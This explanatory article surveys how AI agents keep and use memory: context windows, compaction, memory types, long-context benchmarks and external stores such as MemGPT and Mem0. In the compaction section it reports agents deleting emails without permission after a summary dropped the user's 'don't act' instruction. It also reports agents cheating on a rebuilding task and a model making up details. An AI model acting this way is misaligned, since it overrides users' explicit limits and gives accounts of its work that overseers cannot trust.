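# Agent memory and learning from experience in deployed AI systems

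## How agents store experience, and four views on what to do with it

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through software tools. It reads a description of its situation, requests an action such as running a program or filling in a web form, receives the result, and continues until it finishes the task. Agent memory is any means of keeping information from one step or job available in later ones. The information can be stored in the text the model reads at each step, in files or databases outside the model, or in the model's numerical parameters. To learn from experience, an agent must also change what it does based on the results of its earlier actions.

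Researchers use these words loosely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* and found that papers on "agent memory" differ drastically in their implementations, goals and assumptions. The underlying mechanisms are easier to define.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model's server converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The server then turns the new tokens back into text, which contains either a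 message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call.

The model's calculation depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In most deployed agents, these weights stay fixed during use, so the model handles its thousandth request with the same weights as its first.

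Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens it can process in one call. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and each one lengthens the prompt. The harness therefore has to manage the window. When space runs short, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless" for this reason. A conversation with an agent seems continuous because the harness resends the earlier messages and tool results with every call. OpenAI's interface lets a client refer to an earlier response by an identifier instead, but Codex resends the messages anyway, partly because some customers do not allow OpenAI to store their data.

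A session is one continuous run of an agent, after which the harness empties the context window. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic explained that agents on long projects work in separate sessions, and that each session begins with no memory of what came before. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that reads the same introductory file every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

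### An expense form on Monday and Thursday

A hypothetical agent that files expense claims for a company's staff illustrates where memory can be stored. On Monday, it enters a taxi fare of €42.50 in a web form as "42.50". The form rejects the entry with a message that amounts must be in cents. The agent enters "4250", and the form accepts it. On Thursday, in a new session, the agent has to enter a hotel bill of €118.00 in the same form.

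| Place | Monday, after the correction | Thursday, as the session opens |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The form, the failed entry, the error message, the corrected entry and the acceptance | The standing instructions, the hotel bill and the blank form. Monday's events appear only if the harness loads them |
| Long-term store (files, a database or an index outside the model) | Whatever the harness or the agent wrote there: nothing, a full log, or a note such as "this form takes cents" | The same content, which has no effect until something copies it into the context window |
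| Weights | The same numbers as at release | Still the same numbers, unless the developer has trained on Monday's record and deployed the result |

On Monday the model used the error message in its context window to correct its entry, without any change to its weights. Improvement that comes only from material in the context window is called in-context learning. It lasts as long as the material stays in the window.

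What an agent can retrieve later depends on what a person or program chose to save. A full log keeps the error message from a failed expense claim, along with several thousand tokens of irrelevant page text. A one-line note is quicker to read but may leave out something the agent needs. If it records "enter amounts in cents" but omits the name of the form, the agent may type "11800" for a €118 hotel bill into a different form that takes euros, and claim a hundred times the right amount.

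### Writing, managing and reading

The surveys of 2026 put this into symbols. The simplest version comes from Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the standing instructions $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and the retrieved memory $m_t$. $M$ is the whole memory store, and the model receives only the selection $m_t$ from it. On Thursday, $o_t$ is the hotel bill and the blank form. If retrieval returns nothing, the agent is about as likely to type euros as it was on Monday, even if $M$ contains a perfect note, because $\theta$ and $I$ are unchanged and $o_t$ is much the same.

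Du supplies the other half of the cycle, the change in the store after each action. In notation matched to the formula above, with $f_t$ for the environment's response and any signal of reward:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, o_t, a_t, f_t)$$

The function $U$ writes to the memory store and manages its contents. Du argues that in a well-designed system, $U$ not only appends entries but also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Du calls the whole process a write-manage-read loop. The agent's actions determine what enters the store and the store shapes later actions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

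Du also compares memory to the "belief state" in the theory of decisions under partial information. A decision-maker who cannot observe the full state of the world relies instead on a summary of the past, and an ideal summary keeps everything that matters for choosing the next action. In the expense case, that summary could be a single fact about one field, but on Monday nobody knows which fact will be needed on Thursday.

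Hu and colleagues divide the cycle slightly differently, into formation, evolution and retrieval. These operations need not run at every step, and some agents retrieve only once, at the start of a task. In this formalism, short-term and long-term memory can be the same component used in different ways. For example, one log can serve as a running record during Monday's task and as a source for Thursday's.

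Retrieval-augmented generation fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, and long-context models accept more tokens in a single call. Each solves part of the problem, but *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from memory. In its account, memory also involves deciding what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. A system with a very large context window or good search can still lack reliable long-term memory.

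### Four types of memory

The usual names for the contents of memory come from psychology. In a 1972 chapter, Endel Tulving separated episodic from semantic memory. Renoult and Rugg quote his definitions in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. Episodic memory stores "temporally dated episodes or events" and the relations among them in time and space. Semantic memory is a "mental thesaurus", a person's organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules. Tulving held that semantic memory contains no record of how a person acquired its content. For example, someone may be certain that a euro has a hundred cents but not remember learning it.

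The terms arose partly by accident. In 1987, Tulving recalled a conference in Pittsburgh at which several speakers used "semantic memory", a phrase from an unpublished dissertation, for something quite unlike what memory researchers had been studying since the 1880s. He called that older subject "episodic memory", adapting the name from a book that used the word "nonepisodic", and added that the distinction "was not at all original". In 1972 he described the two as partially overlapping systems and, as Renoult and Rugg stress, made no strong claim that they were separate. Procedural memory, the kind behind skills, entered his scheme later, when his 1983 book contrasted it with the other two. Working memory, the small stock of information in active use, has a separate origin in psychological work of the 1970s.

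AI researchers adopted this vocabulary long before language models. Soar, a program architecture from the 1980s, has a working memory for the current situation and a procedural memory of if-then rules. Later versions added stores for facts and past episodes. Sumers and colleagues applied the scheme to language agents in a framework called CoALA, which most later work refers to.

Working memory in CoALA is the information active in the current decision cycle. The harness builds each prompt from it, and Du equates it with the contents of the context window. Episodic memory stores experience from earlier cycles, such as the log of Monday's rejection. Semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and the agent itself, such as the fact that this form takes amounts in cents. Procedural memory governs how the agent acts. It consists of implicit knowledge in the model's weights and explicit procedures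 in the agent's code, such as a script that multiplies every amount by a hundred before it fills in the form. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to episodic or semantic memory, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

A developer's post on alexop.dev matches the types of memory to ordinary parts of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent: the context window, a text file of project facts that loads every session, folders of written procedures, and a directory of notes that the agent writes for itself.

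It is unclear how much the scheme explains. *Reflexion*, a system from 2023, has a model write comments on its failed attempts and read them before it tries again. Sumers and colleagues class those comments as semantic memory, while *Procedural Graphs* (2026) and Du class them as episodic. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so the label does not determine how such a system behaves. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that CoALA names facts and experiences separately but gives them no separate rules for change. The paper argues that a fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, whereas an experience should fade unless it becomes a lasting pattern of behaviour. Hu and colleagues prefer to sort memory by function, into factual, experiential and working memory. Han and colleagues use the psychological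 terms only as vocabulary and warn against reading them as evidence that a language model's memory is equivalent to a person's.

### Retaining information and adapting to outcomes

None of these categories guarantees that an agent improves. Retention means that information from Monday still exists on Thursday, whereas adaptation means that Monday's outcome changes Thursday's action. The expense agent can retain information without adapting in several ways. Its store may contain the whole log while retrieval returns something else. Retrieval may find the log, but the model may still enter the amount in euros. The model may also copy the wrong entry, since the log contains both "42.50" and "4250".

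An agent can also adapt without retaining the episode. A developer could train the model on a batch of failed claims, and the agent would then enter cents on this form even though the system had no record of Monday. This resembles Tulving's point about knowledge without a trace of its source. Without that record, nobody could look up why the agent enters cents.

Luo and colleagues describe three stages in turning a raw record into a usable lesson. In storage, the system keeps a record of each run as it happened. In reflection, it evaluates a single finished run and stores a critique or correction. In experience, as they use the word, it compares many similar runs and extracts rules that are far shorter than the runs themselves. Monday's log belongs to the first stage, and "this form takes cents" belongs to the second. After rejections from a dozen different forms, the third stage might yield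 "check the required format of a field before filling it in", which would help on a form the agent has never seen. The system first needs feedback at the second stage, because it cannot correct a run without some signal that the run went wrong.

*MAPLE* (2026) uses separate software components for memory and learning. The learning component extracts patterns from past interactions without training the weights. Other work often uses the word "learning" in ways that blur this difference. Sumers and colleagues define learning as writing to long-term memory, so an agent that saves its logs and never reads them would count as a learner. Han and colleagues include a stricter test among their questions for every memory system, asking whether a memory is merely recalled or causes better behaviour later. Answering this requires comparing the same agent with and without access to its past.

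### Four views

Researchers and companies disagree about how agents should learn from experience. In terms of the formula above, developers can put more of the past directly into the prompt, improve the store $M$ and the selection from it, change the weights $\theta$, or hold all of these constant between tested versions.

Proponents of the long-context view expect the context window to be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that trained models given a million tokens of context are "very good at learning and adapting within that context", and placed this ability somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. The only obstacle he named to longer contexts was inference, the work of running the model. With a long enough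 context, the expense agent would still have Monday's session in its prompt on Thursday, including the error message, and nobody would have had to decide in advance what to save. Elaborate memory software may also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions go stale as models improve.

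Supporters of external notes would leave the model's weights alone and improve the store of notes instead. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory that persists between sessions, where the model can create, read, update and delete files. An agent can fetch what it needs from these files and keep its context window free for the current task. The company's announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that agents can "learn from every session" in this way, and that developers can still export and manage the files. Storing a sentence is quicker than training and takes fewer resources, as Sumers and colleagues note. It is also easier to undo. If the form switches to euros next month, someone can find the line about cents and delete it.

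The third view is that reading about a task is a poor substitute for becoming good at it, and that lasting skill requires changes to the model's weights. A note can hold a rule about cents, but it may not be able to hold a sense of which claims an auditor will question, built up over thousands of cases. Patel raised a related objection with Amodei, tentatively paraphrasing the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. He said that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built training environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so today's models may lack that core. Even if a method of learning is missing, that does not by itself prove that the method must work through the weights, but people who hold the third view believe it must. They also accept less transparency, since Han and colleagues rate memory inside the model as harder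 to inspect and edit than an external store, and weakest on audit and deletion.

The fourth view is that a deployed agent should keep its behaviour constant while its developers collect experience, turn it into a new version, test that version and then release it. The new version may contain different weights, revised notes or new code. The warning from Sumers and colleagues about agents that write their own procedures fits this view, and so does the practice of the developer at alexop.dev, who writes and reviews Claude Code's procedures by hand. The drawback is that fixes have to wait for the next release. Until then the expense agent may keep failing on the same form, but it will not start entering cents on all the other forms because of a careless note.

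The first two views disagree about whether a model makes good use of everything in a very long prompt or works better from a few well-chosen records, at the risk that the selection omits the one that matters. Advocates of notes and of weight updates disagree about whether written lessons produce lasting improvement on new tasks, which only measurements of later work can show. Both methods depend on the agent's ability to judge what worked. This is easy when the expense form immediately returns an explicit error message. But if the form accepts a claim that the accounts department disallows three weeks later, the agent gets no such signal, and if it counts the claim as a success, it will store the wrong lesson. The case for tested releases depends on other facts: whether ordinary experience weakens an agent's safe behaviour, how easily an outsider can plant false memories, and whether the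 results of a pre-release test still apply after the agent has accumulated months of notes.

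## Keeping a task's history in the context window

On the long-context view, an agent with a large enough window hardly needs a separate memory system, which mostly adds ways to lose information.

### The case for keeping the whole record

*KVMem* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument that a note can leave out what the agent later needs. Let $C(H)$ be the shortened version of a history $H$. Because shortening discards information, two different histories can have the same short version:

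$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

Suppose an agent files an expense claim on Monday, and the form rejects its first entry, either because amounts must be in cents or because the entry included a stray euro sign. The summary "claim accepted after one correction" fits both cases, so an agent with only that summary can't tell how to enter a hotel bill on Thursday. *KVMem* makes this argument about summaries written during a task, but it applies to any note shorter than the record. With the full log in its context window, the model can judge what is relevant on Thursday, when it also has the hotel bill.

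*AgentLongBench* (2026) provides some experimental support. Its agents solve deduction puzzles, and models that worked from their full history outscored versions with an added memory system at most history lengths. One memory system, MemoryOS, led slightly at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the history grew. These puzzles favour the full record because losing a single clue breaks the deduction, whereas much office work depends on a few facts out of many.

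In his February interview with Patel, Amodei argued that a million tokens of context can amount to days of human learning, since reading a million words would take him days or weeks. He said a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while the model reads the code into its context. He added that customers seldom complain to him that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. When Patel asked about windows of 10 or 100 million tokens, enough for six months on a job, Amodei answered, "This isn't a research problem. This is an engineering and inference problem."

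Patel objected that software is unusual because a codebase already serves as a written memory of the job, which few other occupations have. He also noted that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly that range for two years. Amodei thought broad training and learning in context might together be enough for most of what he expects from AI, but said he did not know for sure. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning on the job, and he named longer context as one of several ideas for achieving it.

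### A budget of 200,000 tokens

Suppose each step of a task, meaning the model's request and the tool's output, adds 3,000 tokens to the prompt. A 200,000-token window then has room for 66 complete steps, and a million-token window has room for 333. If the standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 20,000 tokens, the smaller window has room for 60.

Some tasks use up the budget much faster. In *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, Isabella He (2026) builds an agent that compares eight organisms used in research on ageing. The agent reads one review document of about 41,000 tokens for each organism. The fifth document brings the total past 200,000 tokens, and all eight come to about 329,000.

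The harness resends the history with every call, so the total amount of reading grows much faster than the history itself. Over the 66 steps, the model receives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{66} 3{,}000\,k = 3{,}000 \cdot \frac{66 \cdot 67}{2} \approx 6.6 \text{ million tokens}$$

for a record that is only 198,000 tokens long. A task with five times as many steps would need about 25 times as much reading.

Caching is the usual way to avoid this repeated computation. As the model processes a token, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the server can reuse the stored keys and values and compute only those for the 3,000 new tokens. An agent's prompt normally grows at the end, so nearly all of it matches the previous prompt. With perfect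 caching, the server processes each of the 198,000 tokens once. Providers typically charge less for cached tokens, and Anthropic's interface counts them separately from new ones.

Even so, a long history requires a lot of computation and memory. The model has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for a whole sequence grows with the square of its length, as Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory for Large Language Models*. The cache also grows with every token the server retains. Amodei named this as the difficulty in serving long contexts, because the provider has to fit the entire cache into its processors' memory.

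### What a harness does when the window fills

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives two reasons to shorten a history. The window has a hard limit, and accuracy starts to fall well before that limit, an effect called "context rot". Because of context rot, the materials-research agent *MatClaw* (2026) uses at most 200,000 tokens, even on models with an advertised limit of a million.

Truncation, the crudest method, drops the oldest part of the history. It takes almost no compute, but the oldest part usually contains the user's instructions, so a well-designed harness keeps those instructions.

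A harness can also clear old tool results, replacing each with a short placeholder while keeping the record of the call. Anthropic's version starts at 100,000 tokens by default and keeps the three most recent tool uses. Clearing works best when the tools mostly read things that stay available, because an agent can reopen a file but cannot recover an error message that a web form showed once. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing improved results on an internal search test by 29%, and by 39% when combined with a memory directory. In a separate web-search test of 100 turns, it cut token use by 84%. These are Anthropic's own figures, but *MatClaw* cites independent work from 2025 in which placeholders halved the cost of a programming agent and matched the completion rate of written summaries.

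Compaction goes further and replaces the conversation with a summary. Most harnesses trigger it when the context window is 90 to 95% full. In *RECAP* (2026), a typical example, the harness tells the model that the task has paused and asks for a "handoff summary for another agent", covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. The new context contains the original task prompt, the summary and the latest step. Some harnesses do not carry over the original prompt, so the model loses any instruction missing from the summary.

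The model takes notes on its own initiative, writing findings to a file during the task and rereading them after a compaction. The file can also outlast the session. Sub-agents keep some material out of the main agent's context window. The main agent assigns part of the work to a sub-agent that starts with its own empty window. The sub-agent may read 100,000 tokens and send back one page. Only that page enters the main agent's window, so the main agent has to rely on it without seeing the material behind it.

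All of these methods have drawbacks. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that a compaction takes seconds and requires a full model call over a large part of the window. According to *Slipstream* (2026), the agent normally stops work until the summary is ready. Changing an early part of the prompt also invalidates the cache from that point on, so a harness that edits the context too often can lose the savings the edits were meant to produce.

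### Accuracy in long contexts

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how agents perform as the material around a fixed task grows. Its 15 tasks use simulated versions of email, calendars, spreadsheets, databases and a university course site. In one, the agent has to find every final exam in announcements and emails and list them in a spreadsheet. The request stays the same, but the benchmark varies the number of courses and messages so that the relevant tool outputs total between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. Each model attempts 75 tasks at each length, and a script checks the final state of the files and databases.

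| Share of tasks completed (%) | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

The transcripts contain errors that rarely appear in short tasks. One agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

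The table overstates the effect of length alone. Claude Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, so it could not have held the largest environments in full. Larger environments also have more pages to fetch and more records to combine, which would make the task harder even for a model with perfect recall.

Other tests come closer to isolating the effect of length. *Slipstream* cites a 2025 experiment in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the input still contained all the relevant information. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them were less accurate at the longer length. Most also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

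The decline varies widely between models. In *AgentLongBench*, GPT-4.1 fell below 30 points at a million tokens, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 at two million. Amodei suggests the decline may occur because developers train a model on short contexts and then offer it with long ones. The differences between models fit this explanation, but the tests don't cover how developers trained them. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may decline less.

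In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) disputes that context length causes agents' success to decline on longer tasks. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability $r$, and the steps are independent, it completes $H$ steps with probability $r^H$. At 99% per step, a 66-step task succeeds only about half the time, however well the model reads its context. Mittal tested nine models on artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances, and compared agents that kept their whole history with agents that saw only a recent portion and a carried-over state. Shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that cutting context to save money is likely to backfire.

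That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. The tasks had at most 32 simple operations, far too few to fill a modern context window, and the shortened version removed the agent's own earlier work along with the excess length. The experiment also used older models, such as GPT-4o mini. The paper's projections to longer tasks do not follow from its stated formula. With the paper's average $r$ of 0.61, the formula gives a success rate of about 2% for eight steps, but the paper reports 42%. The experiment does show that a short context hurts performance when it leaves out something the agent needs.

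### What compaction loses

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frequent compaction damages an agent's work, as it should if the agent needs a complete record. The tasks run for hours and include reproducing research papers and rebuilding a program from its behaviour. The study used one open-source harness and forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

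Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not help either. With that file, the two newer models stayed near their ordinary scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped to about 0.24. Which model wrote the summaries mattered more. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed within the margin of error. The experiment covered only three papers, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

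Salle and colleagues think the losses are hard to see in these tasks because the goal never changes and the agent's work is in files, so after a compaction it can reread its own code and carry on. But an instruction about how to work may exist only in the conversation. The program-rebuilding task has three such rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, because each later summary was based on an earlier one that had already lost some. The rules were lost even though the harness's instructions included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The missing rules do not explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

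*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent broke a user's instruction after compaction. The user asked the agent, which ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13. In one session that the paper reproduces, the summary had also restated the task as deleting promotional mail, so an agent could break the user's rule while faithfully following its summary.

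Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% in 44 real programming sessions. Differences between the samples probably account for much of the gap. Wang and colleagues inserted one instruction at the start of a long and often unrelated conversation, and mostly used open-weight models as summarisers. The real sessions came from Claude Code, and many of their instructions described the product itself. Summaries lost 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

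Longer histories make the problem worse because summaries hardly grow with them. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that, across four models of different sizes, making a history ten times as long produced a summary only 0.84 to 1.28 times as long as before, leaving about a tenth of the space for each event. Wang and colleagues also tested a separate component that extracts the user's standing instructions and appends them to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of those instructions. This works for information known in advance to need protection, but it would not save a detail in a tool's output that turns out to matter 50 steps later.

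### Training a model to manage its own context

With a fixed summarisation prompt, the model has to predict what information will be needed to continue the task. Reinforcement learning can instead reward summaries that lead to success. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the results, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely. If the model has to write a summary halfway through and continue from it, the summary is one of those choices. This training takes place before release, so the deployed agent's weights can stay fixed.

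MemAgent, one of several such methods that Salle and colleagues describe, trains a model to read a long input while keeping a memory of fixed length. The model reads one portion of the input together with its current memory, rewrites the memory, and moves on to the next portion. Calls don't get longer as the input grows, so total computation grows in proportion to the input's length rather than to its square. The memory is still a lossy summary, but the model has been trained to write summaries it can use to answer questions.

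Context folding lets the agent structure its own history. The agent opens a branch for a piece of work, such as finding the cause of a failing test, and closes it when the work is finished. The harness then replaces all the steps in the branch with a short result. This is similar to using a sub-agent, except that the same agent does both the main task and the branch. AgentFold trains a model to condense its history as it works. ReSum trains a separate summariser, then trains the agent to reason from the summaries. Cursor, a programming software company, includes summarisation in the training of its Composer model.

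Salle and colleagues suspect that summaries omit rules because a model can continue a task without them, though not correctly. Training with a grader that checks only whether the program works would not fix this problem, and might make it worse by rewarding agents that ignored an inconvenient rule. Developers would have to score whether agents follow the rules as well as whether they complete the task.

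### Reading a long history through code

Recursive language models keep the complete input outside the context window. The harness loads the text into a programming session as a variable, a named piece of data. The prompt mentions the variable, and the model writes code to search it, split it or print part of it. The model can also call itself on each part with a question and combine the answers. To find every expense claim that a form rejected last year, the model could loop through the logs, call itself on each one, and get back a list a few lines long.

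The recursive method helps most when an answer depends on nearly everything in the input, because it can loop over thousands of equally important lines that a summary could not preserve. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which a GPT-5 agent with ordinary compaction scored 70.5 on a set of research questions but 0.1 on a task where almost every line affects the answer. The recursive method outperformed the compaction agent.

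*LOCA-bench* tested a related technique in which the model writes a script that calls the tools and returns only the processed result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%, and less text passed through the window for both models. Compaction changed their scores by less than three percentage points, or two tasks out of 75. A notes directory raised GPT-5.2's score to 44.0% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's to 8.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 completed fewer tasks in a harness that offered sub-agents, 26.7% against 34.0%. In one type of task, it started many sub-agents without the tools they needed, had to redo the work itself, and eventually made up some of the details.

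An agent can use code to access a record of almost any length, but the model again has to decide what to look for. A search of the logs for "cents" will miss the message "enter the amount in minor units". Having a copy of the model read every log would catch it, but this requires one call per log.

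## Keeping records in a store outside the model

An agent that searches its old logs with code is already using an external store, because the full record stays in files and only a selection enters the context window. Supporters of external notes build the whole memory system this way, and much of their work is on choosing the selection and keeping it up to date.

### Reasons to use a separate store

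*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells an assistant that they are vegetarian and avoid dairy, spends hours discussing programming, and then asks for dinner ideas. The full history contains the preference, but the model has to find it among thousands of tokens about code. An external store can hold the preference in one line. The paper also argues that larger context windows only postpone the problem, because months of conversation will eventually exceed any limit.

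A store also outlasts the session, people can read and correct it, and it can reduce token use and response time. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0, their company's memory system, on conversations of about 26,000 tokens with roughly 200 questions each. Sending the whole conversation with every question would put about 5.2 million tokens through the model. They report that Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens than this and cut the slowest response times by 91%. But their token count covers only the memories the system retrieves to answer questions, not the model calls that write and update those memories. Those calls can use more tokens than answering does when an agent stores a lot and looks up little.

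### Scoring memories by recency, importance and relevance

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village in which a language model controls the residents. The system records everything a resident observes as a list of plain sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty", each with the times it was created and last retrieved. The researchers asked a café owner named Isabella what she was passionate about. With a summary of all her experiences, the model gave a vague answer about events and cleanliness, but with a selection of relevant memories it gave a specific one about making people feel welcome.

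The system selects memories by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of simulated hours since the system last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the system creates the memory. Cleaning a room gets 2, and asking a crush on a date gets 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the memory and that of the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system rescales all three quantities so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with every $\alpha$ set to 1. It puts the top-ranked memories into the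 context window until the window is full.

Suppose the expense agent uses this formula on Thursday, when it has to file the hotel bill. In its store, raw recency scores range from 0.027 (for a month-old record) to 1, importance scores from 1 to 10, and relevance scores from 0.10 to 0.90.

| | "The claims form rejected 42.50 because amounts must be in cents" | "Opened the claims form to file a train ticket" |
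|---|---|---|
| Last retrieved | 72 hours ago | 2 hours ago |
| Recency, raw and rescaled | 0.697, 0.69 | 0.990, 0.99 |
| Importance, raw and rescaled | 7, 0.67 | 2, 0.11 |
| Relevance, raw and rescaled | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Score | 2.26 | 1.60 |

The useful memory ranks higher, but if the agent doesn't retrieve it for about 23 days, it falls below a trivial memory from two hours ago. The model is prompted to rate an event's importance by how "poignant" it is, which suits village life better than office work. If the model rated the form's error message 2 instead of 7, the memory would fall behind after about four days.

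The formula also has no term for whether a memory is still true. Recency counts from the last retrieval, so an outdated fact that the agent looks up every day keeps a high score and can outrank a correction the agent has not used since it was written. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

The village's agents also form general conclusions from their memories. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the system gives the model the 100 latest memories and asks it for three high-level questions it could answer from them. The system then retrieves evidence for each question and stores the model's conclusions as new memories, with references to the records that support them. Given only raw observations, a student named Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed in the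 dormitory. He chose Maria, who shared his interest in research, when he also had these conclusions.

### Moving text in and out of the window

*Generative Agents* uses a fixed formula to choose what the model reads. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the model choose, in a design borrowed from operating systems. An operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk, so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and external databases as the disk.

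The window has three parts. The first holds fixed instructions, including a description of the memory system and the functions for using it. The second is a small block of key facts that the model can rewrite. The third is a queue of recent messages, headed by a running summary of older ones. When the window is about 70% full, the harness adds a warning so the model can save what it needs. When it is full, the harness removes older messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and updates the summary. Nothing is permanently lost, unlike in ordinary compaction, because a searchable database keeps every message. Search results come back in pages so one query cannot fill the window.

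Packer and colleagues tested recall with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of the sessions and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the full text. These results show that searching the original text works far better than relying on a summary, but not that the model needed an external store. Each session had about a dozen messages, and at the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five sessions come to roughly 3,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's context window of 8,192 tokens at the time.

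Letting the model manage its own storage also creates a new kind of failure. An agent may archive a critical fact and not know that it is there to search for, which Du calls "memory blindness." MemGPT later became Letta, a platform for building agents with memory (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026).

### Extracted facts, dated graphs and linked notes

Mem0 stores short factual statements instead of whole messages. After each exchange, it gives a language model the two newest messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the conversation, and asks for facts worth keeping. From Monday's session, the model might extract "the travel claims form takes amounts in cents". Mem0 then uses embeddings to find the ten most similar facts in its store. The model compares them with the new fact and chooses one of four operations: add the new fact, update an existing one, delete one that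 the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. To answer a later question, Mem0 retrieves the facts whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

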